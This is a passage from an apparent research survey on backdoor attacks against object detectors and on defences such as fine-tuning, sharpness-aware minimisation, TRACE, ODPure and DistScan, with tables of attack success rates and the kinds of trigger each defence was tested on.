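| Attack | Faster R-CNN before | After | YOLOv3 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
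| Disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The trigger could still do harm after fine-tuning, despite the low success rates for relabelling. The fine-tuned Faster R-CNN with the global backdoor had an mAP of 75.6 on clean images and 47.7 on triggered ones, measured against the true annotations. The trigger was a small patch in one corner and cannot have covered many objects, so the detector must have been missing objects or making other mistakes that the success rate did not count.

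In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested a defender with very little data. They fine-tuned detectors on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, with ten random selections for each size. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which solves

min over θ of max over ε of L(θ + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here θ is the detector's weights, L is the loss, and ε is the small change to the weights, of size at most ρ, that raises L most. The method searches for weights that still work well after such a change, and this search can move the detector further from its backdoored state than ordinary fine-tuning does.

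Neither version was enough, as the BadDet+ disappearance attack still hid more than 40% of signs in most cases, compared with 84% to 98% before. For relabelling, the older BadDet attack usually survived better than BadDet+, except on FCOS. An attacker who adds the penalty to get a cleaner relabelling may therefore make the backdoor easier to remove.

A hundred images is very few, and a company with thousands could train for longer. But even retraining on 21,000 clean images did not remove the noise-square backdoor of Cheng and colleagues.

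### Tests with real triggers

The table shows which triggers each defence has faced.

| Defence | When it acts | Triggers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector Cleanse | While running | Pasted chessboards |
| TRACE | While running | Pasted patterns, and pairs of ordinary objects in dataset photographs |
| ODPure | While running | Pasted chessboards, white patches and Poké Ball pictures |
| Django, ODSCAN | Before deployment | Digital patterns |
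| DistScan | Before deployment | Digital patterns; the check itself uses clean images |
| Module inconsistency | Before deployment, then repair | Digital patterns in the 2026 re-test |
| Fine-tuning | Repair | Mostly pasted patterns; a real T-shirt in one study |

Zeng and colleagues call the Poké Ball a physical-world trigger, but they pasted it into the image files at half strength. The T-shirt result comes from a test in which Ma and colleagues retrained the detector to add two classes, not to remove the backdoor. Doan and colleagues, whose MORPHING attack is triggered by real objects, report that the defences they tried were poorly suited to stopping it.

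Real triggers could weaken some defences and strengthen others. TRACE relies on a trigger producing very stable confidence scores, but a creased shirt seen from the side may not do so. ODPure's restoration model would probably rebuild a cartoon bear on a shirt as faithfully as the shirt itself. DistScan should be less affected, because its check doesn't need a trigger to be present. Researchers could test the run-time defences on physical triggers using Doan and colleagues' published videos of real signs.
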